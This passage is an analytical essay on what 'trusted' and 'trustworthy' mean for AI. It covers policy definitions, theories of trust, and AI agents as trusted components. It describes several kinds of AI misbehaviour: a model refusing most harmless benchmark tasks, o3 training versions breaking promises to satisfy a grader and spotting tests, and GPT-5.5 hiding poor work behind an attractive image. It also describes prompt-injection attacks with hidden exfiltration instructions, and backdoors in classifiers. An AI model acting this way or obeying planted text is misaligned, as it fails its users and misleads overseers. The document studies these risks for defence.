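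Defenders of safety cases can reply that the bias comes from the assignment rather than the format, and that an organisation can give a second team the opposite assignment. Irvine's testers already work like this, starting from a list of ways the system might fail. A written argument makes the second team's job easier, since test results alone do not show how anyone concluded from them that the system is safe. The team can find a weak step by reading the case, but it would have to look at the school itself to discover that the school has a backup company.

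## What "trusted AI" and "trustworthy AI" mean in policy, marketing and philosophy

Official definitions of trustworthy AI have to suit everything from chatbots to hospital software, so they mostly start from lists of good qualities, whereas a safety case starts from one claim about one system. Some of these qualities are properties of a system, some are evidence about it, and a few concern how the public feels. To a security engineer, "trusted" refers to what would break if the system failed, so it also matters whether each definition covers this.

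### The official definitions

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group wrote for it, call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. They set out seven requirements that a system should meet before anyone deems it trustworthy:

- human oversight and informed users
- technical soundness and safety
- respect for privacy and careful handling of data
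- openness about the system and how it reaches decisions
- fair treatment and access for everyone
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability

The list covers failure mainly under its second requirement, which includes a fallback plan, and its last, which includes redress. Other parts have little to do with failure. A hospital's diagnostic model could be accurate, secure and private and still fall short because it uses too much electricity, which may be a good reason to object to the model but not to doubt its diagnoses. In 2020 the group turned the list into a self-assessment checklist, so the evidence that a system meets the requirements may come from the organisation that built it.

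NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework that the institute is now revising, also lists seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, meaning it does its intended job consistently. It is also safe, withstands attacks, protects privacy and limits harmful bias. People can make sense of its outputs, and it is transparent enough for them to hold someone accountable. Validity and reliability form the base, because the other characteristics are worth little in a system that doesn't work. Transparency is closer to evidence of trustworthiness than to a property of a trustworthy system. NIST accepts that a transparent system may be inaccurate or unfair, but points out that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is.

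NIST also calls trustworthiness "a social concept" that is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". If $c_1,\dots,c_7$ were a system's scores on the seven characteristics, this would make its trustworthiness

$$\min(c_1,\dots,c_7).$$

If only the lowest score counted, a hospital could not make up for leaking patient records by explaining its diagnoses well. But that rule fits badly with NIST's advice to balance the characteristics against one another, because giving up some accuracy for more privacy would then make sense only where privacy was the weaker of the two. NIST also says that the characteristics rarely all apply in one setting, and it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. The remark is therefore better read as a warning against averaging. It doesn't identify which weakness matters most, and an organisation needs a security policy or something like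 one to decide that.

The institute's newer work comes closer to addressing the consequences of failure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, who need systems that degrade gracefully and fail safely. One of its examples is a robot with redundant safety systems and a simple, predictable controller that takes it to a safe state. The paper lists these as features that can improve the trustworthiness of an AI system. That is right if the system is the whole robot. If the system is only the AI model inside the robot, the controller makes the robot depend less on the model but doesn't change how trustworthy the model is.

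ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Something is trustworthy in this sense only if there is evidence that it meets those expectations, much as Benzel and colleagues required a component's good behaviour to be demonstrable. The definition applies to organisations as well as products.

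The definition's weak point is the word "expectations". People who know that a chatbot invents references may expect it to invent some, and a chatbot that verifiably invented no more than they expected would count as trustworthy. Stakeholders can also want opposite things, as the film company and the computer's owner did in the dispute over trusted computing. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the committee responsible for the vocabulary, reports that its working group is drafting a longer standard on the concept. The group also decided in 2026 to have a subgroup look for vocabulary gaps between its projects.

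### The AI Act and acceptable risk

One purpose of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI. Assaad complains in *What does it mean for AI to be 'trustworthy'?* that neither the Act nor comparable policies from the United Nations, the United States and Australia define trust. The Act bans a few uses of AI and places most of its demands on systems it classes as high-risk, for instance because they help decide who gets a job. Even without a definition, the Act's high-risk systems are close to what a security engineer would call trusted systems, because the classification depends on what a system could do to people and not on how well it was built.

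The Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. A risk can become more acceptable without the tool becoming more trustworthy. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects one good candidate in twenty, and a regulator accepts this because rejected candidates can ask a person to review the decision. The review makes the risk easier to accept but doesn't make the tool more reliable. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as judging a dependence acceptable, which is what the regulator has done. Calling the tool "trustworthy" on that basis credits it with corrections that people make.

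The Act's defenders can answer that no law can demand components that never fail, but a regulator can demand more evidence where failure would do more harm, as the Orange Book did for computers that held secrets at more widely separated levels. This is a sensible way to regulate, whether or not the Act uses the word "trustworthy".

| Definition | What it names | Does it ask what breaks? |
|---|---|---|
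| EU guidelines | Mostly properties, with self-assessment as evidence | In part, through fallback plans and redress |
| NIST framework | Properties, along with means of checking them | In part, since some failures do more harm than others |
| ISO/IEC vocabulary | A property that requires evidence | Only if stakeholders expect it to |
| AI Act | No definition of trust; duties that depend on risk | Yes, when it classes a system as high-risk |

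None of the four defines trustworthy AI as AI that the public trusts, although the Act and the NIST framework both describe public confidence as a hoped-for result of trustworthiness.

### "Trusted" as a brand

Much of this vocabulary came from computing. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, traces it through research programmes at the US National Science Foundation, beginning with "Trusted Computing" in 2001, followed by "Cyber Trust" in 2004 and "Trustworthy Computing" in 2007. Microsoft had already adopted the last phrase in January 2002, when Bill Gates sent a memo with that title. An internal paper behind the memo named four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. The first three were meant to give customers good reason to trust Microsoft's products, while the fourth describes the company, so even then the brand covered both a product and its maker.

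Wing lists six properties, including safety and usability, that "trustworthy" had come to stand for in computing after two decades. For AI she adds seven more, such as fairness and accountability, and then "others, yet to be identified". The list is reasonable as a research agenda, because researchers can work on the properties one at a time, but a buyer who sees "trustworthy AI" on a product can't tell which of the thirteen the seller means, or whether the seller has decided. Mitja Kara, who writes on AI ethics, counts "AI you can trust" among the established buzzwords and worries that trustworthiness will become a checklist or a branding tool.

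The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European expert group, made a harsher complaint. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) recounts an interview he gave shortly before the guidelines came out. He objected to companies' strong involvement in drafting them, called trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, and said that companies would use it for "ethics washing", meaning a show of ethics in place of the real thing. The charges of incoherence and ethics washing are separate, since companies can misuse a coherent term or use an incoherent one in good faith.

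Baltes and colleagues also show how a seller's interest can affect how trust is measured. They discuss studies of AI coding assistants with coauthors from companies that wanted people to adopt such tools, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Some of these studies measured trust by how often programmers accepted the assistant's suggestions. But a programmer with a deadline may accept code she doubts, and many developers use assistants whose accuracy they distrust. The acceptance rate is also a poor measure of dependence, because a programmer who accepts every suggestion and tests it thoroughly depends on the assistant much less than one who accepts half and tests nothing.

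### Whether anyone can trust a machine

A common view of trust in philosophy supports Metzinger's charge of nonsense. According to Baltes and colleagues, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, and many tie that factor to the possibility of betrayal. You rely on a shelf to hold your books, but it does not betray you if it collapses. The philosopher Mark Ryan argues that people can likewise rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reaches the same conclusion.

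Reserving "trust" for people has a practical benefit, because it keeps attention on somebody who can answer for a mistake. If a hospital says it trusted its diagnostic model, a wrong diagnosis starts to sound like the model's fault. Duenser and Douglas (2023) warn in *Who to Trust, How and Why* that treating AI as ethically responsible obscures the duties of its developers and may help them avoid accountability.

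Duenser and Douglas keep the word "trust" but apply it to both the technology and the people who supply it. A user relies on the first and trusts the second. The distinction explains how someone can distrust a company yet use its product every day, perhaps because an employer requires it. It also fits the security analysis, which would list the model and the company as separate trusted parts.

Alon Jacovi and his colleagues define trust in AI by a contract, meaning a particular thing the user expects the system to do. Trust is warranted when it rests on the system's actual ability to keep the contract. The contract's scope matters because, as Duenser and Douglas put it, we may expect good medical advice from a medical system without expecting legal advice from it. Such a contract serves much the same purpose as a security policy, but Jacovi's account starts from a user's belief about the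 system. A patient whose drug dose depends on a model she has never heard of has no such belief, yet the model is trusted in the security sense because its failure could harm her.

Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers call trust *justified* when it rests on good evidence and *well-grounded* when it matches how the trusted party behaves. In the attacks on trusted execution environments, a cloud customer who relied on a forged attestation report had justified trust that was not well-grounded.

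### Placing trust well

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that campaigns to increase trust have the wrong aim. As Degli-Esposti and Arroyo summarise her view in *Trustworthy humans and machines*, what matters is people's ability to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy. Suppose an AI model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A user who accepts every answer acts on ten wrong ones, and a user who rejects them all loses 90 right ones. Raising trust would make the second user act more like the first, but both would gain more from a way to tell which ten answers are wrong.

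Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, add a psychological reason not to aim only at more trust. Several researchers have found that trust and distrust are related but separate dimensions, so a person can have a lot of both. She may be willing to use a model while also watching for reasons not to follow it. Willingness is enough to get her to use a helpful tool, but she needs to be alert to catch its mistakes.

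O'Neill's aim is close to Benzel and colleagues' engineering rule that nothing should be trusted beyond its trustworthiness. But the rule allows a system to make little use of an excellent component, which O'Neill would count as a mistake. The rule guards against harm from failure but does not address the benefits a society loses by leaving good tools unused.

*AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2025) distinguishes interpersonal trust, which we have in a friend whose character we know, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and institutions will behave predictably. Social trust rests mainly on laws and security technology. You can ask a friend to carry a parcel across town or pay the post office to do it, but only the post office can grow into a worldwide delivery service. Schneier worries that people will mistake a chatty AI service for a friend, and that the company running it will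 profit from the mistake. An assistant might recommend a hotel because it is the best deal or because the assistant's maker took a kickback. He calls such services "double agents" and says, in words close to the security distinction, that people trust them although they are not trustworthy.

He proposes laws, including transparency rules and penalties large enough to matter. He faults the AI Act and similar laws for trying to regulate AIs instead of the people behind them. This seems to misdescribe the Act, whose duties fall on the companies that supply or use AI systems. His broader point holds, because an assistant can pass every accuracy test and still serve someone other than its user.

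That is also why Degli-Esposti and Arroyo think good engineering is not enough. They quote Ross Anderson's definitions but use "trustworthy" mainly for people. They see dependability as applying a policy, and trustworthiness as writing one that serves the people who depend on it. They agree with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum that security can at best produce surety, a kind of safety and certainty, while trust means accepting that another person could harm you. An engineer can accept most of this, because Anderson's definition of "trustworthy" takes the policy as given, and a component that faithfully enforces a bad policy still meets it.

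### Raising trust or needing less of it

Policymakers have good reason to care about public confidence, because distrust can keep people from using technology that would help them. Assaad gives the example of AI-enabled drones that can reach dangerous areas during fires, which communities have been slow to accept because they don't trust the technology.

A security engineer would start by asking what harm the drone could cause. She might keep it away from houses, give the fire crew a separate control that lands it, and delete its footage after the fire. Each measure would reduce how much residents have to trust the drone. They might then accept it more readily, even with no more faith in its software. When people's low confidence in a system reflects a real dependence on it, reducing that dependence can both lessen the need for trust and make the system more acceptable to them.

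The aims diverge over transparency. Policy documents often recommend it as a way to build trust, but Duenser and Douglas report the argument that people who ask for transparency are asking for control, which reduces their need to trust. Many philosophers would agree, since on their account someone you are watching cannot betray you. If a government measured success by how many citizens said they trusted AI, it could record a failure when better monitoring had made trust less necessary, and a success when an advertising campaign had persuaded people to stop checking.

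### Whether the wording matters

Whether a label such as "trusted AI" makes people check less is an empirical question, and the nearest evidence is about how explanations affect trust. Many researchers have assumed that people will trust an AI model more if it explains its outputs. Peters and Visser describe the experimental results as mixed, since explanations increased trust in some studies, had no effect in some and decreased it in others. One likely reason is that a good explanation can reveal a fault the user would otherwise have missed. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in AI, 108 of which connect it with transparency and explainability, and found that the papers often assumed this link but seldom tested it.

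These studies changed what users learned about a system but not its name, so none of them tested the effect of the word "trusted". A simple experiment would give two groups the same AI model with the same planted error, describe it as "trusted AI" to one group and "AI" to the other, and compare the share of each group that caught the error. If the label cut that share from 60% to 50%, about 390 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Until someone runs this experiment, the claim that the label misleads users is plausible but unproven.

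There is better evidence that the words confuse the people who write about them. Duenser and Douglas found that the 172 papers they examined often used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, even though trust is an attitude of the user and trustworthiness is a property of the system. A buyer reading a brochure could understandably confuse them too.

Within a profession, context normally makes the meaning of "trust" and "trusted" clear. A sentence about a "trusted computing base" belongs to security engineering, and one about "public trust in AI" to opinion research. Writers can also state which meaning they intend, as Baltes and colleagues do in one sentence, saying that they mean human trust and not the technical kind found in security. But AI products pass between professions. If a compliance officer calls a model "trusted" because it met the company's checklist, an engineer may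 read the word as a warning, or a manager may read it as permission to remove the human check. Gollmann's wish for more exact words is most compelling for documents that people with different training have to share. In "trusted access" schemes, the word describes the customers to whom a developer gives a restricted model, rather than the model itself.

### Zero trust

*Never trust, always verify* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) describes "zero trust" as an approach to computer networks in which every user, inside or outside the organisation, must prove who they are and keep passing checks to keep their access. Unlike relying on a firewall at the network's edge, this approach gives users no privileges for being inside the network.

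The name "zero trust" is false in the security sense of "trust", because some component still has to check users and decide what each may open. An attacker who controls that component can let himself in, so it is trusted, and so is whatever it depends on. The approach does remove trust by default and much of the damage that one stolen laptop can do, and it may well leave the network with fewer trusted components.

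"Zero trust" becomes less clear when people apply it to AI. Tidjon and Khomh report that some organisations take "never trust, always verify" as a reason to keep full control and not rely on AI decisions at all. They also cite a proposal, called "zero-trust AI", to trust AI while continuously verifying that it deserves trust. A "zero-trust AI system" could therefore mean either a closely monitored model or a system in which no model makes decisions.

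Verification is also harder for AI than for network access. A login server can compare a password with a stored record, but a hospital asks a model for a diagnosis because it has no stored answer, so it has nothing to compare the model's diagnosis with. Someone or something else has to judge whether the diagnosis is right, and the hospital then trusts that judge.

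## AI models as trusted components

A hospital's diagnostic model only gives advice, which a doctor can reject, but an AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools, can also act. Suppose the owner of a small building firm lets an agent read her email, answer messages and pay invoices. Her security policy is that nobody sees her mail unless she would want them to, and that money goes only to people she means to pay. She can look for trusted parts the same way the school did.

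| Part | Fails by accident | Fails by malice | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI model | It pays the wrong supplier | It forwards her mailbox to a competitor | Yes |
| The software that carries out the model's requests | A bug pays the wrong account | It replaces the account number | Yes |
| The company that runs the model | It mixes up two customers' data | Its staff read her mail | Yes |
| Anyone who can email her | A supplier mistypes his account number | A stranger writes a message that steers the model | Yes, if the model can be steered |

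An AI model that can pay invoices from a user's account is trusted because of that permission, whatever its test scores. If it had handled 3,000 trial invoices without a mistake, the user could be 95% confident that it gets at most about one in 1,000 similar invoices wrong. This would be evidence that the model is trustworthy, but it would not reduce what the user could lose if it failed. Limiting the model to drafting payments would reduce the possible loss, because the user might still send a bad draft without reading it properly, but the model could no longer empty the account overnight.

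The last row of the table is awkward because, if the text of an email can change what the agent does, anyone who knows her address may be able to break the policy. By the NSA's definition, she then trusts all of these people, even though she has never met most of them.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when one party tricks it into misusing authority that another party gave it. In the usual example, a compiler has permission to write to the file that records customers' bills. A customer without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills even though it contains no malicious code.

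The remedy for an ordinary program is to attach the requester's permissions to each request, so that the compiler can save a customer's output only where the customer could have saved it. This is harder with a language model, because the owner's instructions and a stranger's email both reach it as text, and nothing in the text reliably shows whose authority each part carries.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls an injection indirect when an adversary puts the instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. An invoice might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward last month's bank statement. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, a security company, has already found phishing emails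 designed to manipulate both the human reader and an AI assistant.

Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, filter them out, or mark which text came from outside. These defences rely on what the model has learned and offer no guarantee, but some recent models resist well. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attack cases against each of five models in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and never against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They succeeded only 2.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, by far the weakest of the five, perhaps because it failed at most tasks, including most of the attackers'.

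GPT-5.5 resisted the attack in all 949 test cases, which puts its failure rate below about 0.3% for attacks like the ones in the set. But a real attacker can keep rewriting a message until it works and then send it to a million mailboxes. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show immunity, and cite a large exercise with attackers who adapted, in which some attacks succeeded against every leading model tested.

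### Taking decisions away from the model

The owner can also change the design so that security depends less on the model resisting attacks. The best-known such design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's earlier proposal to split the work between two models, and it works in four steps.

1. A planning model sees the user's request, but none of the emails, and writes a short program for the task.
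2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and extracts whatever the program needs.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks it against fixed policies.

The interpreter attaches labels to every value it handles. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the labels record where the value came from and who may read it, and that the policies use them to allow or refuse an action.

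Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay her plumber's latest invoice. The planning model writes a program that finds the email, has the second model extract the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. The white text about the bank statement reaches only the second model, which cannot forward anything, and the program contains no forwarding step. Hidden text could still make the second model return the attacker's account number, and the agent would then pay the attacker while following its plan exactly. A policy can prevent this by blocking payment to an account number that came from an email until the owner approves it.

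Outsiders can also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the program pays urgent invoices today and the rest on Friday, a sender can choose between the two by writing or omitting "urgent", but can't add a third option.

CaMeL therefore removes most of the power that people who email the owner had to break the policy. The owner must still trust the planning model, and must now trust the interpreter and the policies too. That is a good exchange, since engineers can test and perhaps verify a small interpreter in ways they can't with a model. But the design also treats everything in the owner's request as her own words. If she pastes a stranger's message into it, the planning model will treat the stranger's instructions as hers.

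The agent completes fewer tasks under this design because the planning model has to write its program before anyone has opened the email. If the invoice reads "same account as last time, see my message from March", the program may have no step for finding that message.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger loss on AssetOpsBench, where one agent assigns parts of a professional task to four others. Over 112 tasks, running every agent under CaMeL lowered the success rate of five models by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning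 ahead.

The same experiments showed that an attack can pass from one agent to another even when each runs under CaMeL. One demonstration used a coordinator, a database agent, and a messaging agent. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator's request to the messaging agent included the summary with the planted instruction in it. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

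Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the gap exists in any system that has at least two agents, a tool that can return an outsider's text, and agents that can pass results along freely. In any such system, some request will deliver the outsider's text to an agent as an instruction. They propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average. In their tests, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no added defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels. The 0.2% figure understates the risk from an attacker who knows about the gap, because all the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL used it and such an attacker would use nothing else.

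Such designs also have to suit the agent's tools. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that work through a command line, where a single tool can do almost anything. It evaluated a simplified control modelled on CaMeL, as well as Progent, a system that restricts an agent's permissions. Nine of the ten results were statistically indistinguishable from having no defence, and Progent cut task completion by 64% to 75% for three of the four models measured. A defence applied to the model itself did better. The result applies only to these adaptations, but it suggests that taking decisions away from a model works best when someone can list in advance what the agent should be able to do.

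### AI judges

None of these controls checks whether the agent does its work well. People can't read everything that AI models produce, so companies increasingly have other models grade it. The success rates on AssetOpsBench, for instance, came from an AI judge that had a description of the expected result. A judge is a trusted component for any decision that depends on its verdict, such as which model a hospital buys or which answers a developer uses for training. Adding a second judge from a different company helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

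*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more choices per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

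Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A system that used both as independent judges would in effect have only one.

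Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. It understated the accuracy of better models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

Raw agreement between two models can be misleading, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity as

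$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement they observed and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement they would expect from unrelated models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers to hard questions without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves. One judge, a large Qwen model, graded a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67%, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. The preference remained after the researchers allowed for each model's true accuracy. They also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different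 developers. They acknowledge that this is a correlation and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

Difficulty seems to explain only a little of why AI judges make the same mistakes, although Knight and Leveson suspected that the hard parts of a problem caused shared mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best judge alone on 71.8%.

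Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, and found that it accounted for only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on these items. Some items may be hard for models but not for people, and this measure would miss them. About half of the confusions on the 51 items came from judges marking a contradiction where most people had not. The cause may not be limited to language models, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of AI judge made some of the same errors.

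### A measured correlation in the common-cause formula

The factory inspectors' $\beta$ was an assumption, but researchers have now measured something close to it for AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. With $p = 0.08$ and $\beta = 0.56$, the formula says that two such judges are both wrong on a fraction

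$$0.56 \times 0.08 + (0.44 \times 0.08)^2 \approx 0.046$$

of the pairs. Independent judges would both be wrong on only 0.64%, about a seventh as many. Hossain and colleagues measured shared errors at 7.7 times the independent rate, so the formula comes close.

The calculation assumes that the judges are equally accurate and that a shared cause misleads all of them at once. It also uses the correlation in place of $\beta$, which is reasonable only when errors are fairly rare. It applies only to work that resembles the 400 test pairs.

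The second assumption causes trouble when a third judge joins and the majority decides. If the three erred independently, the majority would be wrong on 1.8% of pairs. The common-cause model predicts 4.8%. The majority was actually wrong on 6.7%, about a sixth less than the 8% for an average judge working alone. The model's prediction was too low, probably because some causes misled two of the judges and not the third.

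Weaker judges add more independent opinions to a panel, because strong and weak models share few errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small open models to a panel of six strong ones raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three judges from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%, so gaining independence may not be worth losing accuracy. It is more useful to check the judges against a small set of examples whose right answers people have already established.

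This check matters most for work that is hard to judge. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and has people decide whether a client would accept the results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, its developers built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models. But it passed far too many projects from two newer models: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.33%.

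This seems to be because the judge lacks the same skills as the agents. GPT-5.5 had covered up a badly made 3D model of a building with an attractive picture from an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the project in the right software and inspect the geometry, and current agents are weak at using such software. The judge still ranked the AI models almost correctly, so it could help a buyer choose between two of them, but not decide whether either is good enough.

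Models may also be poor judges of their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how the research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. In November 2026 none of six recent models met that standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the models also preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that reviews its own work before submitting it may therefore replace a person's better version with its own. A different model might be a better reviewer, but judging by Goel and colleagues' results, it would also tend to favour work by similar models.

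### Why evidence about models is hard to get

Nobody can write a full specification for most of what a model does. An engineer can state, and perhaps prove, that the interpreter in CaMeL never pays an unapproved account, but she can't define a sensible reply to every email the building firm might receive. Without that definition, a proof checker can't verify the model's replies. Evidence about the model itself therefore comes mostly from observing its behavior, which may be different during testing.

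This can happen without any deceit. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in their simulated offices. They suspect that the model associated the setting with attacks, because the benchmark is well known for testing them. If so, the test understated how useful the model would be in real work.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. Both kinds of model act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so no number of tests under that condition can distinguish them.

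Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on invented documents stating the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

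| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers' wishes would have broken the promise more often in the second column, where the leadership wanted the task finished. Both versions broke it less often there, and the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. Across 14 coding tests on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the models also sided with the grader increasingly often on average. These were unfinished versions from one training run, so the results don't describe the o3 that customers used. But they show that ordinary training for ability can make a model's good behaviour depend on what it has learned about its grader.

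The result also bears on AI judges. Training a model against a judge rewards any output the judge wrongly accepts, so training can find the judge's weaknesses much as an attacker would. The 4.6% of cases that two judges both get wrong may then become a much larger share of the model's output.

Even a well-designed test can fail if the model recognises it. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and submitted the code that the users were supposed to prefer. Anyone who saw only the code would have counted this as loyalty to the users.

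Deliberately planted flaws are even worse. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to hide one using digital signatures. The attacker alters a model so that it checks whether its input carries a valid signature, which can be disguised as tiny changes to an image's pixel values. If it does, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before.

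Only someone with the attacker's secret key can produce such an input. A tester who found one without the key would have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe nobody can do in any practical amount of time. A tester looking for Irvine's hidden login might have hoped for a shortcut, but a shortcut here would provably break the signature scheme.

Someone who could look inside the altered model might notice the part that checks signatures. But for certain simple ways of training a model, Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that even someone with the complete model and its training data can't detect. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Both results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and they don't show that anyone could hide a backdoor in a large language model from people who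 can inspect it.

It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it, as Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). The simplest case is a model $f$ that should compute a linear function, one for which $f(x+r) = f(x) + f(r)$. Instead of asking the model about an input $x$ that an attacker may have chosen, the user picks a random $r$ and calculates

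$$f(x+r) - f(r).$$

If the model is right on nearly all random inputs, this method almost always gives the correct answer for $x$ without ever giving the model $x$. It works only when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Decisions about whether to pay an invoice don't follow one, so the owner of the building firm would do better to limit what a backdoored model could do with her account.

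### What the evidence can establish

Varied tests can still rule out particular explanations of a model's good behaviour, even if they can't rule out all of them. Højmark and colleagues' experiment, which also relied on evidence from behaviour, succeeded because the researchers varied the one factor for which the two explanations predicted different results. A thousand more tests of the usual kind would not have helped to distinguish between them.

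Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can sometimes reveal things that its behaviour does not show. Højmark and colleagues mention cases in which researchers used a model's internal activity to recover reasoning about its grader that the model had not written down. Finding such reasoning is strong evidence of a problem, but failing to find it is weaker evidence that the model is sound, because a method can detect only certain patterns.

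Records of use are less artificial than tests because the inputs are real. If the agent has paid 30,000 invoices without paying the wrong person, the owner can be 95% confident that it does so at most about once in 10,000 ordinary invoices. This estimate holds only if somebody checked the payments, since otherwise the clean record shows only that nobody complained. It also requires that the model has stayed the same, and the owner may not be able to tell whether it has if the company that runs it updates it without notice.

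With a £500 limit on each payment, that bound means she would lose at most 5p per invoice on average to such mistakes, which many businesses would gladly accept for the time saved. She can rely on the record for ordinary mistakes but not for attacks, because an attacker who has found a message that works every time could take £500 with each email. She therefore also needs a daily limit and a way to notice when money is going to a new account.

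### "Trusted" models in oversight research

Some researchers who study AI oversight call a model "trusted" when they assume it will not work against its overseers. The label marks an assumption, though a reader could easily mistake it for a finding. The model is also trusted in the engineer's sense, because the oversight may fail if the assumption is false. Researchers often have reasons for the assumption, such as the model being too weak to deceive anyone effectively. Such a reason is worth stating next to the label, because it could stop being true when someone substitutes a stronger model.

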